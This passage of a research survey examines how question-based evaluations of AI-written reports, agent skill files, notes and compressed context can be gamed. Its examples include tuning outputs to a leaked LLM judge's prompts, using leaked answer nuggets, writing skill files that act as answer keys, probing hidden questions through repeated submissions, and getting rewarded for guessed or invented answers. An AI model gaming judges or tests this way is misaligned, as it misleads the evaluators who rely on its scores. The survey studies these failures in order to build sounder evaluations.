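They had also entered systems in the real evaluation. One, designed to exploit automatic judging, pooled passages from 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt. It came fifth by the automatic scores and 28th by the human ones. A simpler entry re-sorted the organizers' baseline results using a model's grades, which raised the baseline from ninth to fourth place by the human scores. The human assessors covered only 27 queries, so the exact places are uncertain.

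The same model can therefore improve a system and fail to measure the improvement. Clarke and Dietz call this circularity. They argue that a model's relevance grades are just another way of ranking passages, and that only people can judge what is useful to them.

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the same question for written reports. They used 19 report requests from a TREC pilot, each with a title, a problem statement and background on the person asking. Systems had to write reports with citations from a collection of ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Persian. For each request, human assessors had read relevant documents in the original languages and written 10 to 20 question-and-answer nuggets without help from language models.

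The judge, Auto-ARGUE, uses the model Llama 3.3 70B to check each sentence of a report. It decides whether the sentence contains the answer to a nugget and whether the cited document supports the sentence. Dietz and colleagues built a report-writing system called Crucible around the same ideas and the same model:

1. Crucible writes its own list of question-and-answer nuggets for the request.
2. It searches the collection and takes the top 20 documents.
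3. It looks for passages that answer each nugget and extracts a self-contained sentence from each.
4. It picks up to 1, 5 or 20 sentences per nugget, depending on the length of the report, and cites the source of each.

Crucible's design already reflects the scoring format. It beat GINGER, a system that also works from nuggets but was designed for a different evaluation, by 16% to 100%, depending on the measure. Dietz and colleagues attribute the lead to knowledge of the evaluation. The two systems also differ in other ways, such as how they search for and group information, so the comparison can't show how much of the lead came from knowing the format.

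Giving Crucible the judge's prompts was a cleaner experiment because the rest of the system stayed the same. Crucible ran the judge's checks on its candidate sentences and discarded those that failed. Relative to the basic version, filtering by the citation check increased the judge's acceptance rate for citations by 18% to 20%. A filter that also required the extracted passage to cover the nugget increased it by 24% to 33%. Nugget recall usually fell, because the filters only remove sentences.

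A gain on the citation check could be good for readers, who want a citation to support the sentence it follows. It could also mean that Crucible had learned which citations Llama 3.3 tends to accept. The judge's score can't distinguish the two, because the judge has already approved the sentences that remain.

### Knowing the exact questions

In the next experiment, Dietz and colleagues replaced Crucible's own nuggets with the assessors' nuggets, including the accepted answers. Crucible still had to find sentences in the documents, but it could now search for those answers. Nugget recall rose by 44% to 59% relative to the basic version. When Crucible also had the judge's prompts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures: nugget recall, nuggets per sentence, the share of sentences with relevant facts, and citation support.

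Dietz and colleagues do not believe that these scores represent real achievements. They are surely right that the scores are weak evidence of how well Crucible would do without the leak. It is harder to tell whether the reports themselves got better. The assessors wrote the nuggets to capture what the person asking needed to know, so a report that covers more of them may be better, like the hospital note written from leaked probes. To find out, human readers would have to test the reports with questions that aren't on the list.

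For the only human comparison, the authors picked two reports on one request, about lawsuits over Bayer's weedkiller Roundup. One came from the basic version of Crucible and the other from the version with both the prompts and the nuggets. The authors were divided on which contained more relevant facts. The basic report had a wide range of figures on pending cases, lost cases and settlements, while the other identified the parties more clearly. One author found its citations more faithful and was therefore less suspicious of the information.

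Two reports read by the people who built the system aren't enough to show whether the gain was real. Still, if a near-perfect score had meant a much better report, the team would probably have agreed on which report was better. They were more confident about citations, and they recommend that future systems adopt the citation filter.

Results from the 2025 TREC evaluations, which Dietz and colleagues call early, also suggest that the filter made the automatic score less informative. In an evaluation that Auto-ARGUE judged, the filter raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the different versions of Crucible all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a separate evaluation, where people checked the citations, the versions differed much more, from 0.59 to 0.80. The two evaluations used different tasks and slightly different measures, so they did not score the same reports.

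In those evaluations, putting more effort into Crucible's own nuggets also raised nugget recall from 0.27 to 0.33, without any leak. This kind of improvement comes from a better guess at what the requester wants to know and has a good chance of carrying over to questions outside the assessors' list.

### Keeping the questions hidden

A writer can sometimes work out the exact questions without a leak. The basic version of Crucible predicted that one nugget about Roundup would be how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a man named Dewayne Johnson, and that question was on the assessors' list. A sentence Crucible wrote about how many cases Bayer had lost also happened to answer the assessors' question about what the lawsuits alleged. We hope to see overlap like this from a writer who understands the request.

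Predicting the list is more worrying when a language model drafted it. Pradeep and colleagues published the instructions their software gives GPT-4o, which ask for at most 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words each, in order of importance. A developer could run the same instructions on similar documents and get a similar list. Much of the model's selection may remain even if people edit the draft. The writer would then be predicting that selection, which is useful only as far as it matches what readers want.

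Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes having people decide what matters. In her prototype, an expert highlights important passages in the systems' answers or makes notes on them before seeing any suggestion from a model. The model then turns the notes into a clear question and searches the answers for matches, but it isn't allowed to suggest what matters. The expert can also mark a nugget as information to avoid, so that a report loses credit for including it. Dietz describes how the tool works but doesn't test whether the resulting nuggets are harder to predict.

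Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation for lists that already exist. The organizers keep the nuggets and the judge's prompts secret, and developers submit their systems to a platform that runs them on the hidden test. Their example is a TREC track that uses a platform called TIRA. They also suggest using several judging prompts, or a judge model that developers don't have.

Blind evaluation prevents outsiders from objecting to bad questions, because they never see them. One compromise is to publish the intended readers, the kinds of question and their weights, and hide only the particular probes. In the example with 100 facts, publishing the kinds of question raised the share of readers' questions answered from 20% to 50%, and hiding the probes would keep the score at 50% too.

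Each time hidden questions are used to score a text, the score also gives away some information about them. A developer with unlimited submissions could remove one sentence at a time and watch the score. If the score drops, the removed sentence probably answered one of the questions. Reinforcement learning can do something similar, because every reward carries a little information about the questions.

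### Instruction files for a class of tasks

A writer of instruction files needs to know something about the tasks ahead, but a file that contains the solution to one of them is an answer key. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent can open while it works. It required each skill to offer expertise for a class of problems and never the solution to a particular one.

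To enforce the rule, they required contributors to write skills independently of the benchmark and barred task instructions from naming the skill to use. A model-based automated check rejected skills that contained a task's file names, paths, special numbers, expected outputs or exact commands. Human reviewers then looked for other shortcuts. The benchmark kept 87 of the 400 submitted tasks. Each has a verifier, a program that checks whether the agent succeeded.

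The researchers ran 18 combinations of models and agent software on every task, three times with the skills and three times without. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. This is good evidence that instructions can help a lot without containing an obvious answer key. The increase probably overstates how much skills help in general, because the reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference.

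In one task, an agent had to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents made up their own statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the standard method of the US Geological Survey, they passed 68.5% of the time. A hydrologist would need the same advice for any river, so the skill serves a class of tasks.

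Other successful skills are harder to classify. In the ten tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues found that some skills stated the exact file format that the verifier inspects, or a property of the answer that it checks. They advise skill writers to include such details when an agent couldn't infer them. A required format is ordinary professional knowledge if every client of a certain kind needs it, but if only the verifier requires it, stating it only helps the agent pass the test. Screening for file names and special numbers might not distinguish these cases.

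The researchers also let three of the agents write their own skills before attempting the tasks. Their pass rates were 8 to 12 percentage points lower than with no skill, partly because the agents often never opened what they had written. The clearest success was a file that broke the rule. An agent wrote it for a task about the visual stability of a web app, and it named the exact components at fault, listed every label that the verifier would check and gave the order of repairs. The agent passed with this file and failed with the curated skill, which contained only general advice and measuring tools.

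Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *SkillBuffBench*, a benchmark of research tasks in materials science and biology that doesn't have results yet. They also block agents from reaching the publication behind each task, because an agent could otherwise look up the answer that its skill isn't allowed to contain.

The rule is harder to apply when the writer learns from the task itself. *SKILLREVISE* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes a skill, an agent tries the task with it, and the model revises the skill up to three times in response to the verifier's feedback. While revising, the model may use anything it can see about the task. The researchers then audited what remained in the finished skills, using the checklist summarized below.

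| What the model saw during the task | What the skill may not keep | What the skill may keep |
|---|---|---|
| The solution | Final values or an exact code change | Steps for checking an output's format |
| Names and paths | A fixed file name or constant | Advice to look up the name in the task's files |
| The verifier's behavior | Expected outputs, or thresholds that only the test uses | Format and tolerance checks that the agent can run |
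| A repair that worked | A procedure that fits only this task | A rule for that type of failure |

One of its tasks was to speed up a website. With the first skill, the checkout page took 916 milliseconds, and the limit was 800. After feedback on this result, the revised skill told the agent to look for the project's own time limits, measure where the delay occurred, make the smallest repair that addressed it, and rerun the failed check first. The agent then passed. Someone could also use this advice on other websites, where an instruction to get below 800 milliseconds would be useless or misleading.

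The researchers audited only a sample of the skills, by hand, and found no direct answers in it. They acknowledge that feedback from a verifier can still make a skill more likely to fit the visible checks.

With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the method raised the number of SkillsBench tasks solved from 31 to 53 out of 86. Repeatedly rewriting the skills from the same kind of feedback, without the rest of the method, solved only 33, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. But the researchers scored each skill on the same task whose feedback had shaped it. Other models also did better with the finished skills than without any, again on the same tasks, where a skill that only contained the answers would have helped them too. Testing the skill on another slow website with a different time limit would better show whether it works for the whole class of tasks.

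## Answers in the text with nothing to support them

A writer can address the questions readers will ask and still inflate the score, because the scorer checks whether the reader's answer is right, not whether the writer had evidence for it. If the writer of the login note never noticed which endpoint returned the error, they might guess /api/auth/login, since many web applications log users in there. If the guess is right, a reader who repeats it gets full credit. The writer might also invent a supporting detail, such as a line from a server log, to make the reader less likely to doubt the answer.

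Such guesses can be right more often in a test than in use, because the test questions may be about common things or may give away their own answers. The score then overstates how accurate the text will be in use. For example, the next project may use an unusual address, and the note will give the wrong one with no sign of doubt. If the guesses were right equally often in both, the score would still measure accuracy, and readers would lose only the chance to check.

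### Right answers that the notes don't support

Zhou and colleagues study agents that answer questions about long documents from images of the pages. Their agent searches for likely pages, looks at the top three, and must then write down a finding of at most 40 words with its source page. When it finishes searching, it submits its answer and notes. A fixed reader then tries to answer the same question from the notes alone.

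The agent can answer correctly from a page it has just seen even when its notes contain only something like "the chart shows trends". A useful note would give the figure, such as a self-sufficiency rate of 4.7% in 2020.

Before any training, the researchers tested the agent on 500 questions from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark about long PDFs. It answered 172 correctly, but for 43 of those (25.0%) the reader couldn't get the answer from the agent's notes. When the researchers supplied the right pages, the agent answered 181 correctly, but for 77 of those (42.5%) the reader couldn't get the answer from the notes. Having the right pages didn't ensure that the agent wrote down what mattered on them.

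They then trained the agent with a reward that depends on both answers.

| Agent's final answer | Reader's answer from the notes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −0.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 |

A reward for the final answer alone would give the first two rows the same reward. Because training compares each attempt with its group's average, it can encourage or discourage an attempt that earns 0. If seven of eight attempts earn −1 and the eighth earns 0, the average is −7/8, and training encourages the eighth despite its poor notes. If four attempts earn 2, three earn −1 and one earns 0, the average is 5/8, and training discourages the one that earns 0. The agent therefore tends to learn to answer correctly before it learns to take better notes.

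On the full benchmark of 1,082 questions, the notes did not support 19.9% of correct answers after training on final answers alone, and 17.2% after training with the new reward. When the researchers supplied the right pages, the figures were 19.1% and 16.4%. The new reward also improved final answers by 2.3 points on this benchmark and 2.7 on another.

The effect on the notes is small. Each system got roughly 500 questions right, so a difference of 2.7 points is only a little more than one standard error. An agent that had learned only by imitating a stronger model was already at 17.7%. For questions about tables, the new reward raised the share of correct answers without support from 15.2% to 23.9%.

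### Notes that repeat the answer

The new reward also allows the opposite fault. An agent can guess the answer and write it in the notes for the reader to copy. This earns nothing if the guess is wrong, but a lucky guess earns the same reward of 2 as a careful finding.

Zhou and colleagues considered penalizing notes that closely match the agent's final answer, but decided against it because a sound finding often contains the answer. If someone asks for the self-sufficiency rate in 2020, the best note includes "4.7%", and an agent trained to avoid matching the answer would have to leave out the figure the reader needs.

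They check for repeated answers in a separate audit, which covers a different set of notes that GPT-4o wrote from the right pages for the same 500 questions. The reader answered 224 questions correctly from these notes, compared with 151 from the untrained agent's. The researchers then set aside every question whose note contained the accepted answer word for word. The reader got 98 of the remaining 304 right (32.2%), so copying can't explain every success.

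By subtraction, the other 126 successes came from notes that did contain the answer. The audit can't show how many of those were bare answers rather than proper findings. All 500 notes cited one of the right pages, but nobody checked whether the page supported the claims in the note, and the word search misses paraphrases. The audit also leaves out the trained agent, the one with an incentive to repeat answers.

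A stricter check would compare each finding with an image of the page it cites. The researchers left this out of training because it needs a separate model call for every finding, adds noise to the scores and ties the reward to one format of notes.

For some texts, the reader needs only the answer. Canedo (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, tested the error messages that a recipe-conversion service sends to an AI agent when rejecting a request. One version only described the fault, for example that the recipe needed a specific certified brand of gluten-free flour, while another also named the brand. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent completed 60.0% of tasks with the description alone and 96.7% with the fix added. With GPT-4o mini, the increase was from 50.0% to 63.3%, which could have been chance.

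The message gives no evidence that this brand is the right one, and it needs none because the service enforces the rule itself and the agent finds out on its next attempt whether the fix works. A programmer who reads an unsupported claim in the login note may not find out for days whether it is true.

### Invented text that the score doesn't punish

Jeong and colleagues argue that rewarding a summary only for how well it predicts the answers permits the writer to make things up. The answers often need only a small part of the budget, so many different summaries will lead a reader to the same answers. Suppose a summary has a part *a*, which comes from the source, and a part *b*, which the writer made up to go with *a* without using anything else in the source. Then

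H(*Y* | *a*, *b*) = H(*Y* | *a*)

*Y* is the answers, and H is the uncertainty about them left after reading the summary. Adding *b* doesn't change H, so it doesn't change the reward. A language model can easily fill the spare space with fluent text like *b*.

This shows only that inventing answers doesn't lower the writer's score. Inventing them may also raise the score when the source contains only hints of the answer and a plausible guess is often right. One example is an assistant's profile of what a user wants and feels, because users seldom state these things outright.

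MaxIM, the researchers' training method, therefore adds two rewards to the one for the final result. Both come from a critic, a model that estimates how likely one text is given another. Leaving out some scaling, they are

prediction = log *q*(answers | summary) − log *q*(answers | no summary)

grounding = log *q*(summary | what the writer saw) − log *q*(summary | nothing)

Here *q* is the critic's estimated probability, and each reward is an average per token. If the critic gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 with the summary and 0.2 without it, the prediction reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If the probability was already 0.8 without the summary, the reward is 0.

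The grounding reward applies the same comparison to the summary's own words. "Redis" becomes much more likely in a login note when the critic is given the conversation, while an invented detail is about as likely either way and adds little or nothing to the reward. Jeong and colleagues chose this direction because if the critic instead reconstructed the source from the summary, a false sentence added to several true ones might not lower the score.

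The writer updates its summary piece by piece, though, and the formula takes "what the writer saw" to mean the previous summary plus the new material. An invented claim that remains in the summary after one update will therefore look well supported at the next.

The researchers trained versions with some of the rewards removed, using two tasks. One was their multiple-choice test on scientific papers. The other was to keep a profile of a simulated user during a conversation, and GPT-4.1 checked the claims in the final profile.

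| Rewards used in training | Score on questions about papers | Profile claims that GPT-4.1 marked as contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 54.4 | 7.0% |
| Final result, prediction | 51.5 | 6.5% |
| Prediction, grounding | 50.3 | 10.5% |
| All three | 66.4 | 4.3% |

Removing the grounding reward lowered scores on the papers by almost 15 points. Invented claims can't explain the drop, because the papers supported 98.4% of the claims in summaries from the version without grounding and 97.5% from the full version. The full version included more supported claims per summary, 54 compared with 50, and a judge rated it better at preserving earlier material while adding new material. The grounding reward seems to have helped on the papers mainly by making the writer keep more of what it had read.

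The user profiles fit the original argument better. With the grounding reward, contradicted claims fell from 6.5% to 4.3%, and supported claims rose from 22 to 40 per profile. But the version with no reward for the final result had the most contradictions of the four, so the grounding reward alone didn't prevent invention.

Wrong profiles also made the assistant worse. GPT-4.1 rated user satisfaction at 8.58 out of 10 when the assistant saw only the latest exchange and had no profile. The rating fell to 8.28 with profiles from the writer trained only on the final result, and was 8.63 with MaxIM's profiles, hardly better than with none. Yet the two writers' profiles scored almost equally on the accuracy measure used in training, 8.79 and 9.00. Jeong and colleagues explain that this measure covered only the profile at the end of the conversation, so a writer could invent things along the way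 without losing reward.

### What the reader could answer without the text

The subtraction in the prediction reward is useful in any question-based test, because some questions give away their answers. On an early set of four-option questions about the papers, a model chose correctly 67.5% of the time with no summary. Jeong and colleagues then made the options similar in length and rearranged them, and the model's accuracy fell to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

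A reader with no text is still too weak a comparison, because a reader can learn the paper's topic from even a vague summary. When the reader had to choose one of four options, a 100-token summary from an untrained writer scored 88.3%, and a 500-token summary from MaxIM scored 92.1%. Knowing the topic was enough to rule out most wrong options. When the reader could decline to answer and lost points for mistakes, the same kinds of summary scored 7.0 and 66.4. A tester who has to use forced choices could at least give the comparison reader the paper's title.

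Open-ended questions are harder to answer by guessing. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the reader answered only 2.6% of the questions correctly when the notes were empty.

Answers can also leak through other parts of the test and make a good text look useless. In an earlier version of the recipe experiment, error messages that named the fix did about as well as those that only described the fault. Canedo found that the fault descriptions also contained the brands and amounts. The instructions for each task also included the experimenter's description of success, such as replacing coconut milk with regular milk or cream. A script now searches everything the model will see for known fixes, but it can find only the strings someone has listed.

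### Explanations that give away the label

Researchers who score explanations of AI decisions encountered this problem several years earlier. One test of an explanation is whether it helps an observer predict the model's output, or label, but an explanation can pass simply by stating the label.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes an example question about what marathon runners might be prone to if they push themselves too hard. One of the options was "exhaustion", and the explanation was that running too hard is likely to leave you exhausted.

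Their measure starts with how much an explanation improves the observer's accuracy over seeing the question alone. It then separates explanations that leak, meaning the observer can name the output from the explanation without the question, from those that don't. The final score averages the two groups' improvements with equal weight. Suppose 90% of explanations leak and improve accuracy by 10 points, while the other 10% mislead the observer and lower it by 20. The average over all explanations is a gain of 7 points, but the adjusted score is −5.

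The adjustment can reverse a comparison. On a set of common-sense questions, the observer reached 92.3% accuracy with one system's explanations and 90.1% with people's. The adjusted scores were −1.3 for the system and 14.7 for people.

Hase and colleagues estimate that 85% of the human explanations in that set leaked, and 97% in another, so they don't regard leaking as a fault in itself. When they added a penalty for leaks during training, one system's leak rate fell from 85.6% to 75.2%, but its adjusted score didn't improve significantly. This supports the decision not to penalize notes for containing the answer.

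Leaks are also hard to detect. The researchers found 428 leaking explanations by hand in a sample of 600, and their automatic detector missed 87 of them. Asking people to rate the explanations wouldn't have solved the problem, because leaking was the best predictor of a high rating.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) avoids having to detect leaks by removing the explanations before the test. One student model learns to imitate a teacher's decisions from examples with explanations, and another learns from examples alone. Both then predict the teacher's decisions on new examples without explanations. The explanations count as useful if the student that learned from them does better.

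Testing on new examples without highlights defeats what researchers call a Trojan explanation, such as highlighting the first word of a text when the answer is no and the second word when it is yes. An observer who knows this code can predict every answer from the highlights, but the code is useless without them. Genuine explanations can still help. A student trained on 600 film reviews in which people had highlighted the telling passages predicted 81.5% of labels correctly, compared with 75.5% without the highlights. A second way of training on the same highlights gave 75.2%, so the measured value of an explanation depends on how the student uses it.

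Taking the text away makes sense when it is meant to teach something general. For example, a designer could let an agent practice with an instruction file and then test it on new tasks without the file. Taking away the login note wouldn't work, because its reader has no other way to learn which endpoint failed. For a note like this, the tester has to change the questions instead.

### Choosing a check

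| Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The reader answers without the text | Questions that are easy to guess once the reader knows the topic |
| The reader answers from the text alone | Correct guesses, and answers with no evidence |
| A program searches the text for the accepted answer | Paraphrases, while it flags sound findings |
| A judge compares every claim with the source | Facts the writer left out, and inventions the judge accepts |
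| The reader takes the test after losing the text | The value of any text that exists to record particular facts |

Only comparing the text with its source directly checks whether the answers are supported. This takes a lot of resources, but a designer can do it on a sample of finished texts rather than on every training attempt. The writer shouldn't have had access to the judge used for the comparison, whereas Crucible had such access for its citation filter.

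Even this check wouldn't catch the guessed endpoint in the login note, because the conversation happens to confirm it. The programmer has only the note, so they still can't tell whether the writer found the endpoint or guessed it. If someone has kept the conversation, the designer can require the writer to add a pointer such as "message 12" to each fact. Each pointer uses a few tokens, so under a tight budget the note will answer fewer questions.

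## Testing a text on questions it was not written for

A pointer shows where a fact came from, but not whether the text contains the facts people will want next. The writer of the login note could give a source for every claim and still have covered only the questions they expected, so a tester has to ask different ones.

The held-out gap is the score on questions the writer knew or trained on, minus the score on fresh questions from the intended distribution. If readers of a note can answer 90% of the known questions and 65% of the fresh ones, the gap is 25 points. The tester should also measure the gap for a plain text, since it can have one too.

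### Three parts of a gain

Suppose tailoring raises a memory's score from 60% to 80%. The tester compares the tailored memory with the plain one three times:

1. With the known questions and the usual reader and judge, the tailored memory leads by 20 points.
2. With fresh questions and the same reader and judge, it leads by 12.
3. With fresh questions and a new reader and judge, it leads by 9.

Only the questions change between the first two comparisons, so 8 points of the gain are confined to the questions used. Only the reader and judge change between the second and third, so another 3 points are confined to them. The remaining 9 points carry over to both. If *G* is the tailored text's lead over the plain one, then

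*G*(known, usual) = [*G*(known, usual) − *G*(fresh, usual)] + [*G*(fresh, usual) − *G*(fresh, new)] + *G*(fresh, new)

Under the fresh-questions definition, the first bracket is gaming. The table splits the gains of four invented texts from the earlier comparison of definitions, on the assumption that a new reader and judge would make a difference only to the last text.

| Text | Total gain | Confined to the questions | Confined to the reader or judge | Carries over |
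|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support page | 30 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Leaked priorities | 40 | 5 | 0 | 35 |
| Unaided guess | 25 | 22 | 0 | 3 |
| Wording for the judge | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The result depends on which new questions, reader and judge the tester chooses. If the new questions come from the same benchmark as the known ones, the score will still include any gains from familiarity with that benchmark. A much more capable reader may answer well with or without the tailoring, which shrinks the measured gain even if the tailoring was sound. The best reader for the test is the kind of person or model that will rely on the text. To find out whether the reader or the judge caused a change in the result, the tester has to change them one at a time.

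### Picking the best of many texts

A text can do better on test questions than on fresh ones even when nobody has tailored it to the test. Suppose a developer generates 64 memories, each of which would let a reader answer 60% of all questions, and keeps the one that does best on ten test questions. If luck varies independently between memories, the chosen one will score about 93% on the test on average, but a reader using it will still answer only 60% of fresh questions.

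Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, study this problem in data analysis, where it is often called the winner's curse. In one of their examples, an analyst measures how strongly each of 2,000 genes is correlated with weight loss and reports only the strongest correlation. In later studies, the correlation tends to be weaker. They prove that the average inflation of a selected result is at most

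σ√(2*I*/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of independent observations and σ measures how widely each one can vary. *I* is the mutual information between the choice and the results, or how much the choice depends on the luck of the draw. For question scores between 0 and 1, σ is at most ½. A choice among *M* texts can have a mutual information of at most ln *M*. Putting these in gives

expected inflation ≤ √(ln *M*/(2*n*))

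| Test questions | Most inflation expected for the best of 64 | Inflation in the example with 60% memories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The number of questions matters much more than the number of texts. Going from 64 texts to 4,096 raises the limit by only 41%, while cutting the number of questions to a quarter doubles it. The questions have to be independent, though, because ten questions about the same sentence may be little better than one.

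The inflation is smaller when one text is clearly the best, because it would then win with almost any set of questions. On average, it disappears when the choice doesn't depend on the questions. The developer can therefore pick a memory with one set of questions and report its score on another. If they pick again after seeing the second score, they need a third set.

A 10-point gap in the best of 64 memories, chosen with 100 questions, is therefore no evidence of tailoring. Comparing the best memory with a single plain one wouldn't remove the inflation in its score, because nobody selected the plain one for its score. A fairer comparison would use the best of 64 plain memories.

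### One known question and many later ones

AI agents often shorten their context to suit the current question and then have to answer later questions from what remains. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects the answers to those later questions. The main experiment used 300 paragraphs from MultiRC, a reading test with several questions about each paragraph. For nearly every question, annotators had marked the sentences that contain the evidence.

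The researchers treated the first question about each paragraph as known and the others as hidden. A model, gpt-6-luna, judged whether each sentence was needed for the known question, and the researchers kept the sentences most likely to be needed, up to 25% of the paragraph's length. For comparison, they shortened each paragraph to the same length by deleting sentences at random. The same model then read each shortened paragraph and judged whether proposed answers to both the known and hidden questions were correct.

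One paragraph has seven sentences about the Russian poet Pushkin. The known question was whether he was a published author recognized by the literary scene, and the first two sentences answer it. A later question was what was happening to him in 1820, when the government had him transferred from the capital. Selection kept the first two sentences, and the reader then gave the right answer a probability of 1.00 for the known question and 0.00 for the later one. Random deletion happened to keep the second and sixth sentences, and the probabilities were 0.76 for the known question and 1.00 for the later one.

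Yao and colleagues chose that paragraph as an illustration, but a similar problem appears in the averages. Selecting for the known question raised accuracy on it by 11.4 points over random deletion. On the later questions, the difference was −0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The pattern was nearly the same when another model, qwen3.8-flash, was the reader, with a gain of 10.4 points on the known question and a change of −0.6 on the others.

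The average combines two opposite effects. About 35% of the later questions shared at least one sentence of evidence with the known question, and accuracy on these rose by 4.3 points. Accuracy on the rest fell by 2.9 points, because selection kept only 18% of their evidence, while random deletion would be expected to keep 25%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different known question for each paragraph, the two effects shrank to +1.3 and −1.2 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two groups remained, so its direction is better established than its size.

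To check that missing evidence caused the errors, the researchers took later questions that were answered correctly from the full paragraph but incorrectly after selection had removed some of the evidence. Restoring deleted evidence corrected 46% of these errors, while adding the same number of sentences that weren't evidence for any question corrected 20%.

They also had two models summarize the same paragraphs. They either gave the model the known question or told it only that a reader would later ask questions that weren't yet known. The table shows the results for gpt-6.1-sol, the stronger of the two models, alongside those for the other methods. Every shortened text was limited to 25% of the paragraph's tokens.

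| Text | Known question | Later questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 67.3% | 68.3% | −1.0 |
| Sentences selected for the known question | 78.7% | 67.9% | 10.8 |
| Summary for the known question | 89.2% | 69.1% | 20.1 |
| Summary for unknown questions | 78.9% | 79.3% | −0.4 |
| Words chosen without a question | 80.9% | 80.7% | 0.2 |

With the full paragraph, the reader scored about 89% on both the known question and the later ones. Rejecting every proposed answer would have scored about 56%. The summary written for the known question worked as well as the full paragraph on that question, but no better than randomly chosen sentences on the later ones. Telling the writer the question raised the reader's score by about 10 points on that question and lowered it by about 10 on the others.

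### When later questions benefit too

A known question can also be a good guide to later ones. Yao and colleagues ran the sentence-selection experiment on two other collections, in which each question is a claim and the reader judges whether the text supports it. The claims in FEVER are about Wikipedia articles, and those in Evidence Inference are about clinical trials, such as whether one treatment changed an outcome more than another. The table shows how much better the reader did on later questions after selection than after random deletion. Here the researchers counted the 25% budget in sentences rather than tokens, so the first figure for MultiRC differs slightly from the one above.

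| Collection | All later questions | Questions sharing evidence with the known one | Other later questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | −0.8 | +4.3 | −2.9 |
| FEVER | +17.2 | +25.8 | +0.2 |
| Evidence Inference | +12.5 | +21.4 | +9.8 |

FEVER did better than MultiRC partly because about half of its later claims shared evidence with the known one. In the clinical trials, even claims with no shared evidence gained almost 10 points, although the researchers had predicted that they wouldn't. Selection kept 46% of the evidence for those claims, while random deletion kept 25%. Claims about the same trial tend to concern similar comparisons, so a model selecting sentences about one result probably also kept sentences about the others.

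The amount of surviving evidence explains much of the variation. Across the collections, accuracy on later questions rose by about 0.37 points for each extra point of the evidence for those questions that selection kept. The researchers fixed this rule before repeating the experiment with different known questions, and its predictions were off by 3.4 points on average. So a tester who can't ask many later questions could roughly estimate the effect by measuring how much of the evidence for them survives.

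The largest gain on later questions came from recordings of agents handling retail customer service, where selection beat random deletion by 22.3 points. The known question was which identifier, such as an order number, the agent would use in its next action, and the later questions were about the identifiers in the actions after that. A customer usually has one problem, so the next few actions often concern the same order.

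Even there, planning for later questions lowered accuracy on the known one. Another method gave half the weight to the known question and divided the rest among ten later questions that a model had guessed. Compared with selecting for the known question alone, accuracy rose by 12.8 points on later questions and fell by 10.6 on the known one. About half of the gain on later questions came from the reader refusing fewer of them.

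The FEVER result is harder to interpret, because a reader can correctly label a claim as true without having any evidence for it. In a second test, Yao and colleagues let the reader answer "not enough info" and counted this as correct when all of a claim's evidence was gone. Selection no longer had a detectable advantage over random deletion.

This second score doesn't measure usefulness, since a blank page would score perfectly if the reader always replied that there wasn't enough information. Selection kept about 59% of the words in the later claims' evidence, compared with 26% for random deletion, so its readers had more of the evidence to use. Together, the two scores suggest that selection made the text more useful for later claims, but that the first score can't show how often the reader relied on the text.

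### Deleting words without a question

LLMLingua-2, the method in the last row of the earlier table, takes no question as input. It scores each word and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. On the later MultiRC questions with marked evidence, it beat random sentence deletion by 12.5 points. It also did about as well on the known question as the method that selected sentences for that question.

The program tends to remove words such as "the" and "of" first. The shortened paragraphs therefore kept 48% of the evidence's content words, the words that carry most of the meaning, while random sentence deletion kept 26%. When Yao and colleagues compared texts with equal shares of content words, the advantage shrank from 12.5 to 7.3 points. They describe this unplanned analysis as exploratory. In a planned test, they used the program's scores to choose which sentences to keep instead of which words,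 and the program then did no better than chance on MultiRC with this reader.

So a good way of shortening text can help more with later questions than seeing the current question does, but this method isn't reliably good. On the clinical trials, sentence selection beat it by 12.2 points on later claims, although the selected texts were slightly longer. On the customer-service records, the method had no detectable advantage over random deletion because it often removed the identifiers that later actions needed.

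On FEVER, it beat random sentence deletion by 21 points, but the readers may have been guessing. When a fifth or less of the evidence words for a true claim survived, they still called the claim supported 56% of the time, compared with 27% after random sentence deletion.

*Beyond Compressing Everything* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same program with a weaker reader that had to produce answers rather than judge proposed ones. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different places, the reader's accuracy was 78% with the full documents and 36% when the program had cut them to a quarter of their length. A reader may be able to recognize a correct answer from scattered words but not work one out from them.

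### Stored model state

The same problem occurs with artifacts other than texts. As a language model processes a document, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them to generate text. This store, the KV cache, grows with the document's length and can take up more memory than the model itself. Software can compress the cache once and reuse the compressed version for many questions.

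*VarRate* (Esmat, Shah and Jannesari, 2026) compares ways to compress the cache to 20% of its size. Two existing methods, SnapKV and Ada-KV, keep the tokens that the model attends to most as it reads the end of the prompt, which normally contains the question. When it does, compression lowers scores very little. Over 16 tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, SnapKV scored 45.8, compared with 46.0 for the uncompressed cache.

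The researchers then compressed each document without the question and asked the question afterwards. The table shows how scores on three tasks changed from when the question was visible during compression.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
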